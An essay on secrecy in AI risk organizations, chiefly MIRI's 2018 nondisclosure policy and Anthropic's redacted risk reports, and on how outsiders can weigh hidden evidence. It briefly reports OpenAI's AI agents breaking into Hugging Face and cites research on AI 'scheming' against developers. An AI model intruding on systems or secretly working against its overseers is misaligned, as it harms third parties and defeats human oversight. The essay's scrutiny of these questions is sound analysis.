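# Secrecy and undisclosed research in AI risk organizations, and what it does to outside scrutiny

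## Who keeps AI risk research private, and what outsiders must judge

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and has long argued that failure could mean human extinction. Under its new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result stays inside the institute unless someone explicitly decides to release it. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the policy as a break with the openness of computer science, where researchers routinely post their papers online.

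Four days later, MIRI (2018) opened its fundraiser for the year. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, had already admitted in the announcement that donors would now find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support. A small group was warning of a likely catastrophe, asking for money to help prevent it, and declining to show most of what the money paid for. An organization might well act this way whether it had found something dangerous or very little. A reader in 2018 could not directly tell which was true of MIRI, and the same problem now applies to much larger organizations, including the companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

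### The organizations

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was not doing outreach, but the institute has since changed course. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the institute thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. It would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and research would probably take a lower priority than policy and communications. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, then wrote a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A member of Congress held it up in the chamber in January 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Now that MIRI addresses voters and legislators, the research it kept private concerns many more people.

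Conjecture, a London AI safety company, also has a secrecy rule, which it published as its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers information hazards, or "infohazards", which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. One such hazard is information that speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A fairly small group of people think hard about these rules, and two of them, Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, commented on the draft.

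Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell AI systems and also warn about their risks. OpenAI still described itself as a nonprofit research group when it wrote in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in the future. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2018, told Axios that MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

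METR, also in Berkeley, is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and examines companies' claims about their risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Of the bodies here, METR comes closest to providing outside scrutiny, meaning examination of a claim and its evidence by people who neither made the claim nor depend on those who did. It is not fully independent because, as it acknowledges, the companies supply the access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models) it works with.

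### How alignment research can speed up AI

The case for secrecy about alignment work is that its discoveries can also increase an AI system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, even though that isn't the goal. Suppose someone finds a way to keep an AI agent faithful to its instructions over ten hours of work, where earlier agents strayed from them after one. That method would give users a system that does what they asked, and it would also let developers build systems that finish much longer jobs, whatever those jobs are.

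Soares used two analogies to show why this is hard to foresee. Interval arithmetic gives each number a lower and an upper bound, so a user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory alone can't sort photographs of cats, but it was central to how researchers developed machine learning, which can. MIRI ought to spread insights about alignment as widely as possible if they resemble interval arithmetic, but if they resemble probability theory, publishing them might help someone build a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it.

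Researchers often cannot tell which of these a new idea will turn out to resemble, and Soares thought it might take years to find out. That uncertainty supports some delay, but it also makes the worry hard to refute. Almost any idea *might* lead somewhere dangerous, so a rule based on that worry could keep harmless work private indefinitely. Soares acknowledged that some of MIRI's fears might look "paranoid or silly upon reflection". He also thought the concern mattered less if AGI was close, because abstract theory would then have little time to influence it.

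### What an organization can hide

"Private research" can mean technical results, the reasons for believing in the risk, assessments of particular AI systems, or an organization's internal deliberation and dissent. The objections to hiding each of these are quite different, so a justification for hiding one may not apply to another.

MIRI's 2018 rule covered technical results, while its general arguments about the danger of AI stayed in print. The institute said it was looking for new foundations for optimization, the process by which a machine-learning system gets better at its task, and that it would not share the details any time soon. It still published some technical work. In the same weeks, two of its researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, completed a public series of posts introducing its older research programme. The objection to hiding results is mainly scientific, because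 outsiders cannot correct the mistakes or build on the successes. Donors also cannot see what they are funding. But the public can consider whether AI is dangerous without seeing these results.

Hiding the reasons for believing in the risk is harder to excuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) studied how far Anthropic's AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could outrun any attempt to control it, so the size of the speedup bears on how soon the danger might come. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that makes better AI.) METR was free to publish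 its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic withheld from publication a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Citizens and legislators who want to act on the conclusion therefore have to take much of it on METR's word.

A risk assessment is an organization's reasoned estimate, with evidence, of how much danger its AI systems pose. Anthropic's report of August 2026 raises a question of accountability because it exists in a private version and a public one. The public version said the company's research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2, while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low, but judges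 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference is modest, and an outside body caught it. Still, the company was judging its own product, and the people exposed to any mistake could read only the more confident version.

Outsiders must also judge disagreements inside an organization. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further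 detail, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The three researchers also feared that the affair had discouraged open disagreement. That fear matters whichever account is true, because readers of a company's safety report tend to assume that the company's experts broadly agree with it. If those experts fear for their jobs, their silence is no longer evidence of agreement. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, which is a respectable argument for private deliberation. But the fear of spreading dangerous knowledge gives little support to hiding the fact that someone disagrees, because a person can usually say "I think this decision is unsafe" without explaining how to build anything.

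### Why organizations hide it

Organizations worried about AI risk most often say they keep research private out of fear that someone will misuse it, or that publishing it will bring powerful AI closer before anyone can control it. Another motive is commercial advantage, as it is for any company with competitors. Anthropic names this motive openly when it lists computing power and training methods among the things it will not disclose. Convenience is a less visible motive, since publishing takes time and invites criticism. Soares counted it a benefit of MIRI's nondisclosure rule that researchers would no longer feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. That is a reasonable wish in a scientist with half-formed ideas, but someone with weak ideas would want the same thing. A worse form of this motive is embarrassment, when an organization holds something back because it would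 look bad.

One act of withholding can serve all of these motives. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For anyone who fears a race towards uncontrollable AI, that is a safety measure, since faster rivals leave less time to solve alignment. The other developers are also Anthropic's competitors, so the redactions protect its business too. Anthropic also had reasons to care how it looked. METR published its doubts about the August report on the same day as the assessment, and Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading two weeks later (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

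Nothing METR published shows that embarrassment played any part in the secrecy. Anthropic gave METR the data voluntarily and left it free to state unwelcome conclusions, which is some evidence against it. But the stated reason would have been just as true if the real one had been commercial, so outsiders can learn little from it about the mix of motives. They can learn more from how an organization acts. One that worries only about rivals or criminals can show its evidence to a trusted examiner who has promised to keep it confidential, but one that wants to avoid criticism has reason to refuse the examiner as well.

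### The novice's problem

Most people who have to form a view about AI risk cannot evaluate the technical question themselves. Philosophers call people in this position novices, meaning that they must choose between disagreeing experts without being able to judge the disputed question directly. Legislators, journalists, donors and many scientists from other fields are novices about AI risk. The experts fall roughly into proponents, who hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and skeptics, who doubt it.

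Many people found themselves in this position in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The message drew more than a hundred million views within a day, according to Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Elon Musk, who is building a competing laboratory, called the affair a psy-op, meaning a deliberate manipulation of opinion. Coxon also argued that safety decisions should not stay within company discussions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

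A novice who cannot check the claim can still learn something from how people behave. Coxon left two months before receiving shares in Anthropic and gave them up, which makes a publicity stunt a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz goes further and treats insiders' alarm as evidence about the data they have seen. On this view, people with access to the hidden information were already saying that it was grim, so nobody should have been surprised when METR's findings pointed the same way. This argument has some force, but only to the extent that the insiders reached their views independently. Duncan's essay is a hostile history of the community many of them come from, and its best point is that the people warning most loudly of the end of the world share an intellectual upbringing and close personal ties. Agreement is weaker evidence when people learned their reasons from one another, and a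 novice can seldom tell how much of the insiders' agreement arose that way.

The same difficulty arises when an expert is reassuring. An engineer who says the danger is exaggerated, based on test results an employer will not release, is also asking for trust, and the engineer's salary may depend on the answer. Musk had a rival company to promote when he made his remark, and Hubinger worked for a company whose products seem more important if they are powerful enough to be dangerous. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they give a novice reason to want another expert, with different interests, to have looked at the evidence.

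In most fields, novices can rely on other experts having checked the work. Someone who cannot follow a proof can still learn that rival mathematicians have read it and found no mistake, and a patient who knows no statistics can learn that a regulator has reviewed the trial data. Outsiders had no such checks by rival researchers to rely on for the results that MIRI kept private after 2018.

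## What outside checking does and what silence tells an outsider

Rival researchers check one another's work partly because their profession expects it. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists feel bound by. He called the one most relevant to secrecy "communism", meaning that findings belong to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," he wrote. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired Cavendish's talent but also disapproved, and Aldous Huxley thought such a man "selfish and anti-social". On Merton's account, scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive, so good intentions would not have excused MIRI.

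The norm also protects people outside science. Merton thought fraud was rare among scientists because fellow experts could test their results, and he doubted that scientists were more honest than anyone else. Scientists deal mostly with each other, unlike doctors and lawyers, whose clients mostly can't judge their work. He expected some scientists to abuse their authority when they turned to a lay audience and their peers no longer kept them in check. An organization that takes its warnings to donors and legislators without showing its research to rivals is in that position, whatever its motives.

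Merton was too confident about how well scientists check each other's work. Andrew Wakefield claimed in 1998 that a common childhood vaccine was linked to autism, and others took twelve years to debunk the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). Researchers seldom try to repeat one another's experiments, and contradicted results continue to circulate. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a claim, but it makes checking possible, and critics could refute Wakefield's claim because it was in print.

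The philosopher Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, gives a further reason for wanting outside critics. Data alone never settle which hypothesis is right, so researchers connect the two with background assumptions, which they seldom state and which criticism brings into view. For example, someone who finds that a hormone and a behavior go together will conclude that the hormone causes the behavior only if they already assume that hormones regulate what the body does. Longino thinks that for criticism to work, a community needs venues where critics can speak, uptake (members changing their views in response), public standards for judging criticism, and a "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. The last means that anyone's perspective deserves an initial hearing, though people can lose their standing by refusing to engage.

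A closed group could meet all four conditions among its own members by holding seminars, arguing freely and changing its mind. But criticism inside a community rarely reaches the assumptions that every member holds, and Longino warns that these may even grow stronger by surviving so much apparent scrutiny. If everyone at a secretive institute took it for granted that an advanced AI system would pursue fixed goals, they could spend years catching each other's mistakes, and the assumption would come out looking well tested. Longino's remedy is openness to criticism from other communities. When outsiders show that an assumption lacks firm support, she asks a community only to hold it with less confidence, not to drop it. But a group whose work outsiders never see will seldom receive the criticism that would prompt even this modest change.

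### Science behind closed doors

Governments have produced a good deal of sound science in secret. The American national laboratories, which designed nuclear weapons, had a "classified community" with secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees (Westwick, 2000, *Secret Science*). A physicist with a security clearance could write a paper, present it and face criticism from other cleared physicists. Scientists also had a say in what stayed secret. *Secret science* (Manley, 1950) described them as the referees between the demands of security and the openness that research needs.

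Some of this work mattered well beyond weapons. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian Galison (2004) recounts how secret satellites that the United States built to catch Soviet violations of the nuclear test ban led to the discovery of gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from space that became one of the main subjects of astrophysics. So secret research can produce knowledge, but it matters how many competent people are inside. Galison put the number of Americans with clearances at four million, and estimated that the classified literature was five to ten times larger than the open one. A nonprofit with a secrecy rule has far fewer people inside who can criticize its work.

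Expert review inside a closed system can still miss basic faults. Galison points to two planned projects, an X-ray laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion and an airplane powered by a nuclear reactor. Both rested on "a doomed set of assumptions about science and technology", and he judges that neither would have survived open international review. The Navy lost $2.7 billion on its A-12 attack aircraft, which it developed in a program closed even to most people with clearances. We would expect such failures if Longino is right, since able people were working from premises that nobody outside could challenge. But governments waste billions on public projects too, and Galison doesn't compare the rates, so his cases don't show how much more often closed review misses basic faults than open review does.

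Some insiders reached a similar view. In 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz told the secretary of defense that there was far too much secrecy, and that unilaterally disclosing a good deal would be better than keeping the existing system. The United States had led in microwave electronics, computing and transistors, all fields where it had opened up its research, though it had also spent heavily on them, so openness doesn't fully explain its lead. Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb had not stopped Britain and China from building one.

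A better argument for keeping researchers apart comes from mathematical models of how scientists share results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a community whose members each talk to only a few others is more likely to settle on the right theory than one where everybody hears everything. In the fully connected community, a misleading early result can persuade everyone at once, leaving nobody to pursue the alternative. The effect is fragile, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that other modelers made it disappear by adding more researchers or by making one theory more clearly better than the other. Zollman's scientists also still share their results with their neighbors, which a closed group does not do.

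John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes further and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be open or transparent. He draws on climate science and on the different ways non-experts learn from experts. He has a point about lay readers, since few could interpret raw results and they might mistake an ordinary disagreement between colleagues for a scandal. But Merton and Longino care mainly about openness to other experts, which benefits novices even if they never read the research.

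### What a novice can still go by

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Secrecy affects some of these much more than others.

Secrecy keeps any argument that depends on private results out of public debate. Goldman thinks that even a novice who can't follow the premises may learn something from watching a debate, because an expert who keeps answering objections that the rival can't answer probably knows more. Secrecy makes this evidence less reliable. Suppose a skeptic argues that some safety method is bound to fail on large AI systems, and a group has an unpublished experiment in which it worked. The group has to let the objection stand, and the audience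 will reasonably give the point to the skeptic, since it would see the same thing if the group had no experiment.

Agreement from outside experts disappears as well, for a reason that Goldman works out with probabilities. Say that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and expert Y then agrees. What Y's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

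If Y would agree with X equally often whether H is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, however distinguished Y is. Suppose a novice starts at 50% and thinks X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H should move the novice to 80%. If Y agrees with X nine times in ten regardless, the novice should stay at 80%. But if Y has examined the evidence, and would agree nine times in ten when H is true and only three times in ten when it is false, the ratio is 3 and the novice should move to about 92%. Outside experts who haven't seen a hidden result can do little more than follow X. Insiders have seen it, so their agreement can count as evidence, though it counts for less if they learned their standards from X.

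A researcher who earned a reputation through published work keeps it after joining a secretive group, and it remains a reason to think the private work is competent. But the reputation becomes less informative over time, because it does not show whether the last five years of work were as good as the five before.

Secrecy does the least damage to evidence about interests, because outsiders can often find out who pays a researcher and what the researcher stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been biased, or they may have sponsored work on better drugs. A novice can reasonably trust an expert with a stake in the conclusion less, but can't tell from these figures how much less in a particular case.

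Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Secrecy weakens this evidence but doesn't destroy it. A closed group can still publicly predict how soon AI systems will manage some task, and novices can check whether it was right. Predictions kept inside the group don't help novices, and can mislead them if the group later releases only the ones that came true. Novices can't use the most important claim, that AI could cause human extinction, to judge a group's record, because they would have no time to act once it was confirmed.

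All five take some judgment to use. A novice already needs to know a little about the field to tell whether two experts are independent or whether a successful prediction was a hard one. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### When silence is evidence

An outsider can also learn from the fact that a group has published nothing, but how much depends on what the group would have done if it had something. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has good results. (The numbers here are only for illustration.) In a field where people normally publish what they find, a group with good results might stay silent for a year with probability 0.1, perhaps because a paper was late. A group with none might stay silent with probability 0.8, since it could still put out something minor. After a silent year the outsider should calculate:

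P(good results, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 11%

Now suppose that the group has a blanket policy of nondisclosure. With good results it stays silent with probability 0.95, since it might make an occasional exception, and with none it is certain to stay silent:

P(good results, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 49%

The outsider has learned almost nothing. Silence can no longer discredit the group, and it can't vindicate it either.

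Waiting helps a little. If the chances are the same every year and the years are independent, eight silent years under the blanket policy lower the outsider's estimate to about 40%. Two silent years under the publishing norm would lower it below 2%. The blanket policy also lets disagreements persist. After one silent year under the publishing norm, a supporter who starts at 80% would fall to about 33%, and a critic who starts at 10% would fall to about 1%. Under nondisclosure they stay at roughly 79% and 10%, and neither is being unreasonable.

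A blanket rule of secrecy is partly meant to keep outsiders from learning anything from a group's silence. If a group went quiet only when it found something dangerous, everyone could infer from its silence that it had. American officials who classify information have to consider something similar, since according to Galison, merely hiding the government's interest in a subject can count as an advantage worth protecting. A group that really is handling dangerous ideas therefore has good reason to stay quiet about its harmless work too, but then donors and critics can't learn anything from its silence either.

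A group's decision to adopt such a policy could still be evidence about its results. If groups with good results were twice as likely to adopt one as groups without, an outsider who put the chance of good results at 50% should raise it to 67% on learning of the policy. If they were half as likely, the outsider should lower it to 33%. Nobody has the data to say which is closer to the truth, because few groups adopt such policies and their results mostly stay hidden.

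If an outsider knows nothing else about a group, its decision to keep research secret should probably not change their estimate of whether it has real discoveries by much. A group that has found something alarming has an obvious motive for secrecy. But if Merton is right that recognition is all a scientist gets to keep from a discovery, a group with real discoveries gives up much more by hiding its work than a group with none. On the other hand, a weak group that mainly wanted money would probably do better to publish mediocre papers than to tell its donors that they will see less, as MIRI told its own. Adopting a policy of secrecy is better evidence that the group sincerely believes in the danger, though that belief may be wrong.

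### Which claims rest on the hidden material

None of this applies to claims that don't depend on what the group is hiding, so an outsider should ask whether each claim does. MIRI's published arguments that advanced AI is dangerous don't depend on its private research, but any claim that the research was going well did. METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic falls in between, because METR could publish only part of its evidence.

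Critics are wrong to dismiss a public argument because its author keeps other things secret. Doing so violates universalism, another of Merton's norms, under which scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria and not by who makes it. Proponents also make a mistake if they answer a public objection by hinting at private evidence. An argument that used to stand by itself then depends on something outsiders cannot examine, and they should lower their confidence in it.

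Even if a claim doesn't seem to depend on the hidden material, it may be less secure than it looks, because the group may be hiding evidence against it. Drug companies have withheld unfavorable results, and a company could publish one sound trial while withholding two that failed. The published report would be accurate, but doctors would still be misled. This risk is smaller for an argument that readers can work through themselves than for experiments that the group selected from those it ran.

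### How much review public AI safety research gets

Even AI safety research that nobody is hiding often goes without peer review. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that researchers in the field tend to post their work on preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, or on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of this research. One reason for skipping review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, heard weaker reasons from researchers outside universities, who told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already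 worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

Formal review would not necessarily serve AI safety researchers well. Reviewers often disagree with one another, and some overworked computer scientists have ChatGPT write their reviews, a practice that one major conference has publicly condemned. Discussion on AI safety forums is often quicker and more detailed. So the field has venues for criticism, the first of Longino's conditions, and its researchers respond to the criticism they get.

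It does much worse on equality of authority. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people only after existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Some established academics have looked at LessWrong and concluded that its users are overconfident amateurs. University researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods. Each side therefore loses the critics most likely to notice its unexamined assumptions.

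Some scientists think the damage already shows. One team compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with studies from fifty years ago in which researchers persuaded themselves that apes had learned language. The team noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers, and that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behavior. They took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. By Goldman's ratio, ten papers by overlapping authors are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

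Many studies also depend on access to models that only their developers control. A skeptic who doubts a result on a company's unreleased model can't rerun the experiment unless the company agrees, and outside evaluators such as METR work under the same constraint. Companies decide what their own researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company, but if it is accurate, a shortage of alarming papers from OpenAI is weak evidence that its researchers have found nothing alarming.

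## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep research private by default

The former OpenAI employees described a company where other departments could hold up a paper, but at MIRI after 2018 nearly every result started out private. Soares wrote in MIRI's announcement that the institute would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. This is much stricter than the ordinary caution of withholding only results that seem harmful, because a harmless result with no obvious use would normally stay private too.

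The rule covered most of MIRI's work, but Soares wrote mainly about a new programme that had grown out of ideas from Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and himself. Its aim was "deconfusion", or reaching the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, a bright child, like the best mathematicians of 1700, may wonder how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. Later mathematicians worked out the right concepts, which an ordinary student can now learn. Soares thought that AI researchers, himself included, were still confused in this way about what it means for a powerful system to "optimize" something, or for people to "aim" such a system.

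Most modern AI systems come from gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. Soares worried that a powerful system built this way might pursue goals its designers never intended, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for spreading their genes. MIRI therefore wanted new foundations for optimization that people could understand from the start. It also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran software experiments on some of the deeper alignment problems. Its researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose strict rules catch many mistakes before a program runs. Soares gave no further technical details.

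MIRI kept publishing from its older programme, Agent Foundations, which studies mathematically how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's review of its work in 2018 lists more than twenty public papers and posts. Garrabrant, who led the programme, had predicted the year's progress in five areas, and the public work fell short of his predictions in three and matched them in two. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI warned readers not to judge its overall progress by these scores. It also declined to make predictions for 2019, because it couldn't tell what it would disclose. Outsiders therefore lost a public track record even for the programme that stayed partly open, and a track record is one of the few things a novice can judge by.

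### Secrecy before the announcement

MIRI was already cautious about publishing. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the announcement, recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction, one of MIRI's main results, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as a claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7. MIRI took similar care with timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice, which Salamon called an even more extreme example because logical induction at least contained a moderate amount of mathematics.

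In both cases outsiders can compare the fear with what happened, at least up to 2018. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, a successor of timeless decision theory. That is weak evidence that the ideas were harmless, because he was worried about what might happen five or ten years after an insight. But it suggests that MIRI needed very little reason to start worrying.

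Yudkowsky described a more ambitious kind of secrecy in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. He wrote that a trustworthy project to build AGI would need "research closure", the ability to keep ideas and code within a trusted part of the organization by default. He distinguished several levels of closure. At the "token" level, researchers can hold back a discovery, but somebody always objects that another group will publish the same thing in six months. At the "improving" level, those who understand the danger form a closed group with the leadership's approval. At the "adequate" level, everyone on the project agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know.

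Yudkowsky expected a careful project to need a lead of at least a year over its less careful rivals. Its first AGI would be safe only with precautions that held it back, and anyone who got hold of the code could remove them. He also guessed that leaked design ideas would let someone build an uncontrollable system with a tenth of the labor. If he was right, closure makes sense for whoever is ahead in building AGI. MIRI wasn't building one and had no lead to protect, so only his worry about leaked ideas applies to its 2018 policy. Closure was also just one of six requirements, which included trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, and Yudkowsky thought no existing project met them all. By his argument, secrecy doesn't count in an organization's favor if it lacks the rest.

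### Urgency, half-formed ideas and focus

Soares's first reason for the policy was that MIRI was in a hurry. He thought AGI was a likely cause of human extinction or something comparable, that nobody knew how much time was left, and that MIRI would do more good by working on the problem directly than by explaining itself to others. He also thought researchers could clear up some confusions only after others, so having more people elsewhere work on different parts at the same time would help less than one might hope.

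But a shortage of time is also a reason to let other people start from your results. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where a reader called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on closely related questions, replied. TurnTrout understood MIRI's reasons but thought it would be frustrating to spend the time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Soares conceded that the later MIRI released something, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it. Besides, being in a hurry is only a reason not to write polished papers. Donald Hobson, another reader, suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it was confident that they were safe, because dedicated people would read them anyway. Many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet, and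 some of them might join MIRI in five years better prepared.

Soares doubted that the notes would help. He compared MIRI's ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could convey his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, so MIRI could wait to publish. Readers of its papers often misunderstood what they were for, which suggested to him that they weren't getting much out of them.

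This comparison is weak because Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, as Soares mentions. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private until he could explain them properly, Maxwell would have had to start without them. Perhaps ninety-nine readers in a hundred would gain nothing from half-formed ideas, but publishing them is worthwhile if the hundredth can complete them. Soares agreed that the policy would make it harder to work with the few outsiders who shared MIRI's interests, and called this a real cost. He invited them to get in touch or consider joining the institute.

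Soares put less weight on focus. He observed that people working alone have often done the early work in a science, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating their ideas into everyone else's language, and that startup founders report finding secrecy useful. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's post, found this persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolated work in the 1940s with giving him confidence in his own judgment. Neither example supports keeping results private for long, though. Grothendieck later joined the mathematical profession, and a startup eventually has to sell its product to customers, who find out whether it works. Such examples also leave out the people who worked alone for years on a bad idea, because we rarely hear about them.

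### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The reason for secrecy most specific to MIRI is the fear that alignment insights would speed up AI. Soares's analogies range from interval arithmetic, which represents insights that would not speed it up, to probability theory, which represents those that would. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, interval arithmetic guarantees that its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03, which makes the answer safer to rely on but no quicker to compute. MIRI would have good reason to publish an insight like that, so that the people building AI would adopt it.

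For insights more like probability theory, which fed into modern machine learning, Soares wrote only that it was "much less clear" whether spreading them would do good. That is weaker than calling it harmful, and it leaves a good deal to judgment. Suppose (with invented numbers) that publishing an insight is worth 1 unit to alignment whatever its kind, and costs 10 units if the insight also speeds up dangerous AI. If p is the chance that it does, publishing is worth

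1 − 10p

which is positive only if p is below one in ten. Someone who thinks the harm would be 2 units should publish whenever p is below one half. Soares offered no estimate of the probability or of the harm. Since nobody could tell in advance where an insight would lead, he concluded that MIRI should be willing to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

Delaying publication helps only if MIRI learns something in the meantime. Sometimes it would, since a few years of further work might show where an idea leads. But machine-learning researchers are best placed to notice that an idea would speed up their field, and they would not see it. MIRI would be guessing about a field that, as Soares acknowledged, it didn't focus on.

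This reason is also in tension with the one about half-formed ideas. If outsiders can't understand MIRI's early thoughts well enough to use them for alignment, they probably can't easily use them for anything else. The danger arises later, when the ideas are clear enough to use. Soares could reply that nobody can take back a private notebook once it is public, so MIRI has to decide about the early version with the mature one in mind. That is fair, but it means the danger alone gives little reason to hide an idea that nobody outside could develop.

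The policy also had to end at some point to do any good. Soares expected most of MIRI's impact to come from worlds in which its research succeeded and AI developers learned the result. So on his own account, the institute was choosing when to release its main findings and to whom. He wanted to keep the option of showing some only to other closed safety groups, or to groups strongly committed to security and the common good. He gave no date or test for release apart from the expected safety benefit.

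### Thinking in closed rooms

Soares also argued that MIRI's researchers needed to be free of "walls within their own heads". Many of them knew that an insight about alignment might one day help somebody build more powerful AI, so they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. That was most of their ideas, because thinking through the consequences takes a lot of effort. Soares believed that this put a wide area off limits, possibly including most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. If everyone agreed beforehand to keep their ideas private, they could follow an idea first and worry about its consequences afterwards.

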